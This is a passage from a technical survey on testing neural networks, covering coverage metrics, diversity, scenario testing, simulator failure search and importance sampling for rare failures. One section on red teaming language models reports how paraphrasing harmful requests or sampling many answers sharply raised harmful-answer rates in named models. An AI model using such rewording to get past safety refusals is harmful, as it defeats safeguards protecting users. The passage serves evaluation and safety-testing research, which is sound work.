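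Surprise coverage considers many neurons together. It starts from the activations that a test image produces across a layer and measures how far they are from those of the training images. In one version, d₁ is the distance to the nearest training image of the class that the network has assigned to the test image, and d₂ is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. The surprise of the test image is d₁ / d₂. A low value means that the image resembles familiar examples of its class, and a high one that it lies far from them, perhaps near the border with another class. The tester chooses a maximum value, divides the range up to it into m buckets, and computes

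SC = (buckets that contain at least one test image) / m

A good score requires test images with every degree of surprise, from ordinary to strange, but they do not have to be strange in many different ways. An image with thick fog and one with a pedestrian in a carnival costume may fall into the same bucket, in which case adding the second does not raise the score.

All of these metrics depend on settings that the tester must choose, such as t, k or the width of the buckets. Yuan and colleagues found that the scores are highly sensitive to these settings, and they found little guidance in the literature on how to choose them. A developer who needs a high score could pick settings that produce one.

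### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Researchers have tried in several ways to find out whether any of this matters for safety. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage correlates with robustness, meaning resistance to small, deliberately misleading changes in the input. They trained 25 image classifiers from four architecture families on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each classifier with three methods of producing adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They then retrained each classifier separately with the examples from each method, which gave them 100 networks, including the 25 originals.

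For each network, they calculated coverage on the standard test images and estimated robustness with the CLEVER score, which approximates how much an image must change before the network's answer can change. The Kendall correlation between neuron coverage and this score was between −0.16 and −0.29. A Kendall correlation is +1 if two measures rank every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, these values mean that the network with higher neuron coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 58% to 65% of pairs.

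A supporter of coverage could fairly object that this comparison keeps the tests fixed and varies the network, whereas testers use coverage to compare sets of tests for one network. In an analysis closer to that use, from the same study, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness. They found no positive correlation for any coverage metric. One possible reason is that retraining can alter a network's output on any input, so it may not repair the weakness that the examples exposed.

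Earlier papers had reported that tests with high coverage find many failures. *DeepXplore* and its successors generated such tests by altering images, often with techniques from adversarial attacks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tests probably found failures because of the search for adversarial examples, rather than because of their high coverage. Such examples exist almost everywhere in the space that the metrics divide up, so a search can find them whether or not it raises coverage.

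Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this more directly by deliberately raising coverage. They took existing attack algorithms, which search for images that a network misclassifies, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. It also made the network's predictions more concentrated in a few classes, although a good test set should produce a wide range of predictions.

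Harel-Canada and colleagues changed the coverage themselves, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, an algorithm with two goals usually does worse at each than an algorithm with one, so some of the drop in defects found may come from the divided effort rather than from coverage itself. Even so, a developer who generates tests this way faces the same trade-off and would find more failures by leaving coverage out.

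Researchers have also compared coverage with gradient-based attacks as a way to generate tests. These attacks calculate which change to the pixels would most increase the network's error, and then make that change. In 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues made this comparison in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* and cast doubt on the usefulness of tests generated to raise coverage. Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended the study with four data sets and nine models in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed that gradient-based attacks uncover defects more effectively and found no significant gain from retraining on examples that improve coverage.

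Their results still leave a role for coverage, because retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found. The two methods therefore seem to find different weaknesses, and a developer who used only the more productive one would miss some.

### Diversity as an alternative

Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, which a driver will rarely encounter. For safety in ordinary use, it matters more whether coverage helps a tester choose among natural images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. Using five networks and four data sets, they compared coverage with a simpler criterion, how much the test images differ from one another.

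They first defined a fault as a group of similar misclassified images, much like a failure region. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on most of the images from one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images from that group, but only 28% and 30% of the images from other groups. The groups therefore seem to represent partly separate causes.

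For diversity, their best measure was geometric diversity. A separate network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, converts each test image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. These lists form the rows of a matrix V, and the diversity of the test set S is

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

The determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span in feature space. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and are separated by an angle α, it equals sin² α. Two identical images score 0, two that differ by 10 degrees score 0.03, and two at right angles score 1. The researchers checked the measure by building sets of 100 images from one class, then two, up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A rival measure based on file compression barely changed and took about an hour per set.

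They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated how well each metric tracked the number of faults in a set. The ranges below cover the five sizes:

| Network and images | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.13 to 0.19 |
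| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.22 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.36 |

These are Spearman correlations, which also compare rankings. Diversity had a positive, statistically significant correlation with faults in nearly every case, while most of the results for coverage were not significant.

Some correlations between coverage and faults did not look like chance. On Fashion-MNIST, k-multisection coverage did about as well as diversity for sets of 300 and 400 images. On CIFAR-10, a metric that counts how many neurons rank among the most active in their layer had correlations of 0.27 to 0.36 for sets of 200 to 400 images, though almost none for 1,000. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested seven coverage metrics at five set sizes on each network. With 35 comparisons, one or two would be expected to pass the usual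 5% threshold even if coverage were unrelated to faults. They conclude that coverage is not a reliable guide to faults in natural images, which seems fair.

Diversity is the better indicator but still a weak one. A correlation of 0.39, the highest in the table, means that differences in diversity account for about 15% of the variation in how the test sets rank by faults. A tester choosing 300 images to label from a huge collection gains something by picking a varied set, but a varied set can easily miss a serious fault.

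The measure also does not depend on the network under test, so a tester can calculate it without access to the network and before anyone has labelled the images. But the same images get the same score whether they are used to test an excellent detector or a terrible one, and the score cannot reflect a weakness that only one detector has. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue for pairing metrics based on a network's structure with metrics independent of it. The evidence from Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggests that the independent metrics would contribute more.

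### Were the early metrics badly designed?

Supporters of coverage accept much of this evidence but argue that the failure of neuron coverage does not rule out coverage based on a better unit. Code coverage works because lines of code correspond to steps in the program's logic. If individual neurons do not correspond to anything similar, researchers need to find a unit that does.

In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) propose concentrating on the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions. Xie and colleagues go further and try to reconstruct the steps of a decision. They work backwards from the network's answer, layer by layer, and calculate how much each neuron contributed to it. The largest contributors in each layer form a path, analogous to a route through a program. A test set gets a high score if its images follow many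 different paths, or use the same path with different activations.

Their experiments suggest that the paths identify neurons the network relies on. When they blocked the neurons on an image's path, the network's answer changed in 98.9% of cases on average. Path coverage also distinguished between test sets of the same size with different numbers of natural errors, which older metrics had failed to do in earlier work. This is some of the better evidence for coverage because it does not depend on adversarial examples, although it comes from the metric's designers.

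Yuan and colleagues take a whole layer as the unit. Their metric, Neural Coverage or NLC, measures how widely the activations in a layer vary and how they vary together. For each pair of neurons i and j in a layer, the covariance is

cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

over the test images. It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC ignores the signs, averages over all pairs in a layer, and adds up the layers:

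NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where m is the number of neurons in the layer. The formula has no threshold and no sections, so the tester has no settings to choose.

The case for NLC rests on a revealing experiment. Yuan and colleagues took the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and made two poor substitutes from just 100 of those images by adding faint random noise, one with 10,000 noisy copies and one with 100,000. For a standard classifier called ResNet50, the three sets added the following to the coverage that the training data had already achieved:

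| Test set | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different images | 2.15% | 8.52% | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54% | 28.37% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52% | 26.96% | 0.05 |

The older metrics gave their lowest scores to the real test set. A developer targeting k-multisection coverage could triple the coverage gain by throwing away 99% of the images and adding noise to the rest. NLC ranked the real test set first for every image classifier the researchers tried, and for an older type of text model trained to classify film reviews.

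NLC also did well as a guide for generating tests. Starting from 1,000 images, Yuan and colleagues repeatedly blurred, rotated or otherwise altered them and kept the changes that raised a given metric. Using NLC this way produced more errors than using any of the other metrics or making random changes.

### The 2026 critique of NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage metric. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, because the new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. NLC can fall when tests are added, because it measures how spread out the activations are on average. In their example, two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, which makes the variance 100. Two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5.

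The detector with four neurons has the same problem. NLC is 0.14 for the pedestrian and the parked car alone. Adding the person pushing a bicycle, the only test that reveals the fault, lowers the coverage score to about 0.10, because that image produces moderate activations that lie between those of the other two images.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated that the value could fall, and their software updates the score only when a new input increases it. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 after +10 and −10. If +10 and −10 come first, it starts at 100 and stays there. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and 10.42% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

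NLC scores are also hard to interpret. The metric has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell whether a score of 400 is nearly complete or barely a start, or when to stop testing. It is also supposed to reflect every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined.

They also dispute the experiment with the noisy copies. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, but a set of only odd cases could be diverse and still leave ordinary driving untested. Diversity also depends on how it is measured. By one measure based on activations, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the diversity of the full set. These are reasonable grounds for not treating any one ranking as the truth, but they do little to support the older metrics. Few people would trust a pedestrian detector more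 after testing it on 10,000 noisy copies of 100 street scenes than on 10,000 different scenes.

Kim and colleagues also examined the assumption that a test set which causes more errors deserves a higher score. Yuan and colleagues had altered images with adversarial techniques, kept only those that the network still classified as before, and expected a good metric to rate these below the ordinary test set. Kim's team made 101 deliberately flawed variants of a network and counted how many each set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered images 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it suggests that they are not clearly worse.

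How much these criticisms matter depends on what the developer wants from the metric. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can guide an automated search for failures, and they call that part of the original study properly designed. The failures that such a search finds are real whatever the score. But an assessor who wants to write "the tests covered 95% of the network" in an assurance case cannot get that percentage from NLC, and the percentages from the older metrics have little connection with faults.

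### Coverage of operating conditions

Code coverage is a good way to find what has not been tested yet. With a neural network, it makes more sense to look for those gaps in the real-world situations tested than in the neurons activated. Anyone can understand that no test showed a child at dusk and arrange one that does, but it is hard to know what to photograph to make neuron 14,203 exceed 0.4.

To measure coverage of operating conditions, a tester lists the factors that could affect the component and divides each into levels. For a pedestrian detector, the factors might include weather, light, speed, distance, clothing and how much of the person is visible. For a language model, they might include the language of the prompt, its length and its subject. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take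 more than 18 years at one minute per simulated run.

Pairwise testing reduces this drastically by requiring only that every level of each factor appear at least once with every level of each other factor. The method is easiest to see with three factors of two levels each, which have eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Standing |
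| 2 | Day | Wet | Walking |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Walking |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Standing |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of levels. Fewer tests are needed because each one covers three combinations, one for each pair of columns.

Testing every combination of ten factors with five levels each would take nearly ten million tests, but a few dozen can cover every combination of levels for every pair of factors. There are 45 pairs of factors with 25 combinations each, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations in total, and each test covers 45. At least 25 tests are necessary, since any two factors alone have 25 combinations. Those 25 tests are enough for at most six factors, but a standard construction handles ten factors in 50 tests, and software that searches for compact test sets can often find smaller ones.

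Pairwise coverage assumes that failures depend on at most two conditions at a time. In the small example, no test has a pedestrian walking at night on a wet road. If the detector fails only when all three conditions coincide, perhaps because headlights reflected from the road blur a moving figure, all four tests will pass. With ten factors, any three have 125 combinations of levels, so 50 tests can include at most 40% of them. A tester can instead require coverage of all triples, which takes at least 125 tests, or of larger groups, with the number of tests multiplying by about five for each factor added to the group. It is hard to know how large the groups should be for a learned component, because nobody can tell from a network's weights which combinations of light, clothing and background will make it fail.

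The list of factors can also be incomplete. If the developers never thought of wheelchairs, the test set can cover every pair on their list without including a wheelchair. A program can find the factors instead. Kim and colleagues describe a method called input distribution coverage, which trains a second network to summarise images as a small set of numerical features, then measures how many combinations of these features the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. Such a method does not rely on engineers to think of the factors, but it cannot have a feature for wheelchairs if its training images contain none. Its features may also be hard to interpret, so a tester who finds a combination missing from the tests may again not know what to photograph.

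### Why full coverage gives no failure probability

Suppose a detector passes a test set that covers every pair of conditions. This result rules out one kind of ignorance, since the developers can no longer say that they have never tried the detector in fog or with a partly hidden pedestrian. It does not tell them how often the detector will fail. If wc is the probability that condition c occurs in use and θc is the probability of failure within that condition, the overall failure probability is

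θ = Σ wc × θc

Full coverage means the tester has tried every condition, or every pair of conditions, at least once. One success in fog is very weak evidence about the failure rate in fog, because foggy images differ in countless ways that the label doesn't record. A detector that failed on 1% of images under every condition would pass all 50 pairwise tests about 60% of the time. Even if the tests were random draws from real use, 50 passes without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

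Coverage also ignores how often each combination occurs, so a rare combination counts as much as an everyday one. The detector whose only failure is missing children would get the same score on a quiet country road as outside a primary school, where it would encounter children more often.

The same reasoning applies to neurons, where the weights are even harder to obtain. A tester can learn how often real traffic puts a given neuron into a given section of its range only by recording the network's activations in that traffic, and could then count the failures directly. For operating conditions, a tester could estimate each θc by running many random tests within each condition and take the weights from traffic data. That would produce a failure probability, but it would require both a large volume of tests and the operational profile.

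## The case for targeted tests

Few testers have the time or the traffic data to run many random tests in every operating condition. Advocates of targeted testing propose running many tests only in the few conditions where they suspect a failure or where a failure would do the most harm. They argue that most random tests are easy, so testers learn little from them. A pedestrian detector that almost never misses an upright adult in daylight will almost certainly recognise the next one, so that result should hardly change anyone's opinion of the detector.

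### 300 tests or 300,000

Suppose that wheelchair users appear in 0.1% of the images a detector processes in use, and that its safety requirement allows it to miss them in at most 1% of those images. A detector that just meets the requirement misses a wheelchair user with probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5 per image, or once in 100,000 images. A tester who draws images at random from real use needs about 3/10^-5 = 300,000 tests without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this. Only about 300 of those images would show a wheelchair user, and the other 299,700 would provide no information about how well the detector recognizes wheelchair users.

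A tester who uses only images of wheelchair users needs only 300, because 3/0.01 = 300. Multiplying the 1% bound by the condition's share of use gives the same 10^-5. Targeting the condition cuts the number of images by a factor of 1,000 because the condition makes up a thousandth of use, and the reduction would be larger for a rarer condition.

The calculation assumes that the tester knows what share of images contain wheelchair users. Near a hospital, that share might be 2%, and the same 300 failure-free tests would bound their contribution to the overall failure rate only at 2 × 10^-4, which is 20 times the earlier bound. The test images must also be a fair sample of wheelchair users. If all 300 show one person in one chair, they count as far fewer than 300 independent tests.

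The 300 tests place no bound on failures outside the condition. A detector could pass them all and still miss everyone carrying an umbrella. The 300,000 random tests require far more work, but they bound the failure probability over all images, including those with umbrellas.

A tester who suspects several conditions must test each one separately. Ten such conditions take 3,000 tests, or more if she wants 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once. She can get this by allowing each bound only a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the number of tests per condition to about 530. The total is still far below 300,000, but she needs to know which ten conditions to test.

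### Scenario-based testing of vehicles

Vehicle engineers often start from descriptions of traffic situations. They could wait for these situations to occur in ordinary driving, but most right turns do not involve a cyclist, and most of those that do are uneventful. In scenario-based testing, engineers set up the encounter on purpose and repeat it with variations, usually in a simulator. Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *SCEML*, work through an example at three levels of detail:

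| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car turns right at an intersection while a cyclist crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5 to 3.5 m, car speed 1.0 to 2.0 m/s, bicycle speed 0.8 to 1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m, car speed 1.3 m/s, bicycle speed 1.0 m/s |

Experts can discuss the functional scenario in ordinary language, and a simulator can run the concrete one. The three ranges produce 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios in steps of 0.1, and more than 418,000 in steps of 0.01. The cyclist sets off only when the car comes within a certain distance, so that the two approach the crossing together at any combination of speeds.

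Engineers can also give each range a probability distribution. If the distributions match real traffic, tests on random draws from them give a failure rate for this kind of encounter, which serves the same purpose as the 1% in the wheelchair example. Evenly spaced values like those in SMIRK's grid cannot give such a rate.

A scenario can test whether the car stops in time, which a set of photographs cannot. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give this as a reason to generate scenarios more systematically. They report a view from a research seminar that accuracy, varied inputs and neural coverage provide only limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, but the point seems sound.

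Engineers write some scenarios from experience and extract others from recorded drives. Schütt and colleagues concede that the resulting collection may be incomplete.

### Testing for known kinds of defect

Testers can also choose tests based on how similar components have failed before. Programmers know that software often breaks when it divides by zero, so they test it with a zero as input. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this practice to learned components.

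The process has four steps. The tester picks a metric or method, such as a check for missing weather conditions, and identifies the kind of defect it could expose. She applies it to the existing test set and adds new images if the result falls short of a target. She then runs the component on the new images and keeps those on which it performs worse, because they have exposed a weakness. She can repeat the process with another metric to look for a different kind of defect.

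Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and on one that marks railway tracks in images. They lacked the resources to collect new photographs, so they altered existing ones:

| Component and measure | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% with artificial snow |
| Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 98.33% with synthetic images that produce new patterns of neuron activity |
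| Overlap between marked and true image areas | 57.68% | 43.87% with artificial fog |
| Overlap between marked and true image areas | 57.89% | Below 5% with artificial sensor noise |

The fog result illustrates what a suspicion adds to a coverage score. The railway images had almost complete pairwise coverage, with 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the score could not reveal that fog was missing, and someone had to think of it.

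As with any targeted set, these percentages don't measure how often the component fails in use. If 1% of the stop signs a car passes are in snow, and real snow is as difficult as the artificial kind, the overall miss rate rises only from 3.33% to about 3.6%. In a snowstorm, though, the car would miss one sign in three. The third step also selects images because the component does badly on them, so a tester could raise the set's failure rate almost as high as she liked.

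The 98.33% figure deserves the most suspicion because a computer created those images to produce unusual neuron patterns, and a camera may never record anything like them. Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether artificial inputs could occur in the operating domain before relying on them. They also state that there is no guarantee for inputs outside the test set, and suggest a monitor that blocks unfamiliar inputs during use. With such a monitor, the stop-sign network missed 7.9% of the snowy signs that it did not block, but the car would still need a safe way to handle the blocked ones.

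### Searching a simulator for failures

A computer can search for dangerous situations that nobody has described. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains a common form of this search and applies it to agents that have learned a task by trial and error. The program begins with a collection of random starting conditions, called seeds. In driving, a seed could be the initial positions of the car under test and the vehicles around it. The program picks a promising seed, changes it slightly and runs the simulation. It records any failure, and if the run was unusual or came close to a failure, it adds the new conditions to the collection. It repeats these steps with another seed until time runs out.

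For a car with emergency braking, the program could measure how close a run came to failure by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Suppose the car stops two metres from a child who steps into the road. The program makes the child start slightly later, and the gap shrinks to one metre. It keeps that change and tries a slightly faster car. After a few hundred such changes, it may find a collision that would occur once in many thousands of random runs.

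A search that pursued only small gaps could spend all its time on variations of one near miss, so many searches also reward novelty. One method, by He and colleagues, measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first's output for every situation the search has visited. A poor prediction indicates that the situation is new.

They also train a second agent on the records of the search, then look for starting conditions from which it does better than the original. This comparison helps when nobody knows the best possible behaviour. In five simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, they found an average of 2,518 cases per task in which the original agent could have done better. Most of these need not be dangerous, since an agent can be wasteful without causing harm.

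A search guided by near misses works best when failures give some warning. A detector might recognise pedestrians perfectly unless one particular advertisement is behind them. The car would stop at a comfortable distance in every other run, so there would be no near misses to guide the program towards the advertisement. The program could still find the failure by chance or through the reward for novelty.

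The number of collisions found also does not measure risk, because it depends on how long the search ran and how many variations of the same collision it recorded. Each collision is still useful to a developer if the simulator is accurate enough that the collision would also happen in reality.

### Red teaming language models

The equivalent for language models is red teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system produce output its developers have forbidden. The team chooses a kind of harmful answer, writes prompts meant to elicit it, and judges the responses. It then bases new prompts on those that worked or nearly worked. Developers can train the model on the successful prompts and ask the team to try again.

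Rewording a request can make a harmful answer much more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used a language model to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without asking for anything deceptive. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test that used only the original wording would have suggested that the model was safe.

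Repeating the same prompt also reveals failures. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These results depend on an automated judge, and even rare mistakes matter over 10,000 answers for each request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from its mistakes.

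A red-team test that finds no failures is more reassuring when the team is more capable. To estimate how often a failure would occur in ordinary use, testers need to correct for how they chose their prompts.

### Turning skewed tests into a failure probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can also estimate a failure probability if the tester can calculate how much more likely the method made each input. This is also importance sampling, but applied to the choice of inputs instead of the model's answers.

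Let p(x) now be the probability of input x in real use, and q(x) its probability in the tests. With φ(x) again marking the inputs on which the component fails, the failure probability is

θ = Σ p(x) · φ(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · φ(x)

The second form multiplies and divides by q(x), which changes nothing as long as q(x) is not zero. But it is now an average over the tester's own distribution, so she can estimate it from n skewed tests:

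estimated θ = (1/n) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over the tests that failed

A failure on an input that the tester made 500 times more likely counts as one five-hundredth of a failure.

Suppose she wants the detector's overall failure probability and deliberately draws half of her 1,000 test images from those with wheelchair users. Within each half, she samples as real use would:

| Images | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Failures | Weighted failures |
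|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a wheelchair user | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| All others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted failure rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The weighted estimate is 0.02/1,000 = 2 × 10^-5, which is 500 times lower. A tester sampling at random from real use would need about 500,000 images to see ten such failures.

The estimate is less precise than ten failures would normally make it, because all ten involve wheelchair users. The 500 tests on other images found no failures, but that only puts the failure rate on those images below about 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. A single failure in those 500 tests would have raised the estimate to about 0.2%.

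Importance sampling also requires the tester to know both probabilities for each input on which the component fails. A simulator can often calculate them because it draws every speed and position from a known distribution. A person who writes a prompt on a hunch cannot calculate how likely she was to write it, so importance sampling cannot correct the results of ordinary human red teaming.

### How importance sampling fails silently

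The worst error occurs when the skewed tests miss a failure region. If real use includes pedestrians with umbrellas and the tests have no chance of including one, the formula gives no weight to failures involving them. More tests of the same kind will make the estimate converge on a number that is too low.

A small but positive chance of testing each kind of input is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but it may not help in practice. Suppose the detector always fails on umbrellas, which appear in one image in 10,000 in real use. The tester concentrates on wheelchairs and reduces the share of umbrellas in her tests to one in a million. In 10,000 tests, she has a 99% chance of seeing no umbrellas, which would make her estimate of the failure rate too low. If she does see one, it carries a weight of 100 and adds one percentage point to her estimated failure rate, which is 100 times too much.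 The method is unbiased only because these errors cancel out when averaged over many testers.

The testers can't detect the problem from their results. Testers usually judge the precision of such an estimate by how much the weighted results vary. An umbrella in the tests would have made the results vary widely, but there was none, so they look consistent.

Mixing in some ordinary tests limits how much a single result can distort the estimate. If a tenth of the tests come from real use, no failure can have a weight above ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a version of this method. Its altered model produces harmful answers more readily, but its probabilities for each next word can be mixed with the original model's so that every answer the original could give remains possible.

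However, a tenth of 10,000 tests is only 1,000 images, which have about a 10% chance of including an umbrella. The tester would need about 30,000 ordinary images to raise this to 95%. She still has to rely on random testing to find failures that nobody suspects.

### Accelerated traffic since 2023

The best-known use of these ideas in vehicle testing is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The researchers wanted to estimate a vehicle's crash rate in ordinary traffic without simulating all the uneventful driving between crashes, so they trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations for the vehicle under test.

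Automated vehicles are difficult to train because dangerous moments are so rare that the useful information is lost among ordinary ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for these vehicles, explains that the team therefore removed the long periods in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light.

The resulting traffic is far more dangerous than real traffic, so the team weighted each crash to correct for the difference. If real drivers cut in dangerously at one opportunity in 10,000 and the trained vehicles do so at one in ten, a crash caused by such a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. With this correction, the team reported testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster "without loss of unbiasedness".

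That claim applies to the simulated traffic, whose probabilities the researchers know. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate will include only half the crashes that cut-ins would cause. An unbiased method can also produce an estimate that is usually too low.

Later work has focused more on discovering failures. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a platform with two kinds of traffic, one that matches the statistics of ordinary driving and one that makes rare critical events more frequent. The platform's stated purpose is to uncover unsafe events that nobody had anticipated.

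The platform's developers then used it to build a driving test for automated vehicles in a simulated version of Mcity. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) explains that the test continuously generates dangerous situations suited to the vehicle being tested. The developers compare the simulation's critical events with real-world data, and also examine traffic density, vehicle speeds and waiting times at traffic lights. If the critical events are realistic, there is more reason to trust the weights.

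Such a system can surprise its creators because the simulated road users interact in ways nobody scripted, but it can only combine behaviour that those road users are capable of.

### Rare outputs of language models since 2024

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wanted to estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling. To check their estimates, they needed to know the true probability, so they chose a very simple problem. They asked how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as computer code and Spanish words.

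They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and selected tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 2^16 (65,536) runs. A token with a probability of one in ten million has less than a 1% chance of appearing at all in that many random inputs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first calculated how much each possible input token would raise the target's score and sampled the helpful tokens more often. The second started from a whole input and changed one token at a time, favouring changes that raised the score. It could therefore find tokens that raise the score only in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

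Another method recorded the model's internal activity on a sample of inputs instead of searching for a triggering input. It split each record into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned n records into n² artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a fixed-length code, and it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen code. The probability that a random input produces that code is still easy to estimate, because the codes behave like random numbers. If a language model had a failure whose trigger was equally hard to find, importance sampling would give an estimate of zero, while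 a method that analysed the model's internal workings might still detect the danger.

The next advances dealt with more realistic outputs. In 2025, Jones and colleagues extended the question from single tokens to forecasts of harmful behaviour across a whole deployment. In 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to full answers from models in general use, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on most commercial systems.

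The silent failure has also occurred in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling on Wu and Hilton's small models often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had also seen zeros. Their accuracy score was undefined at zero, so they applied a correction fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer facing a real rare failure would not have those probabilities, and they propose a score that remains finite when the estimate is zero.

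They also propose another estimation method, which breaks one rare event into several more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the same as eight successive chances of one in ten. The method starts with many samples of the model's internal activity and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these samples, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the selection. Multiplying together the shares kept in each round gives the estimated probability. The variations must remain typical of real activity, and some of the method's worst underestimates occurred where the assumed distribution of activity did not match the real one.

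This method was more accurate on average than the older one, but its errors varied more from token to token. The older method recombines internal records and tends to overestimate the rarest events. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate on average.

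## The case for combining tests with other evidence

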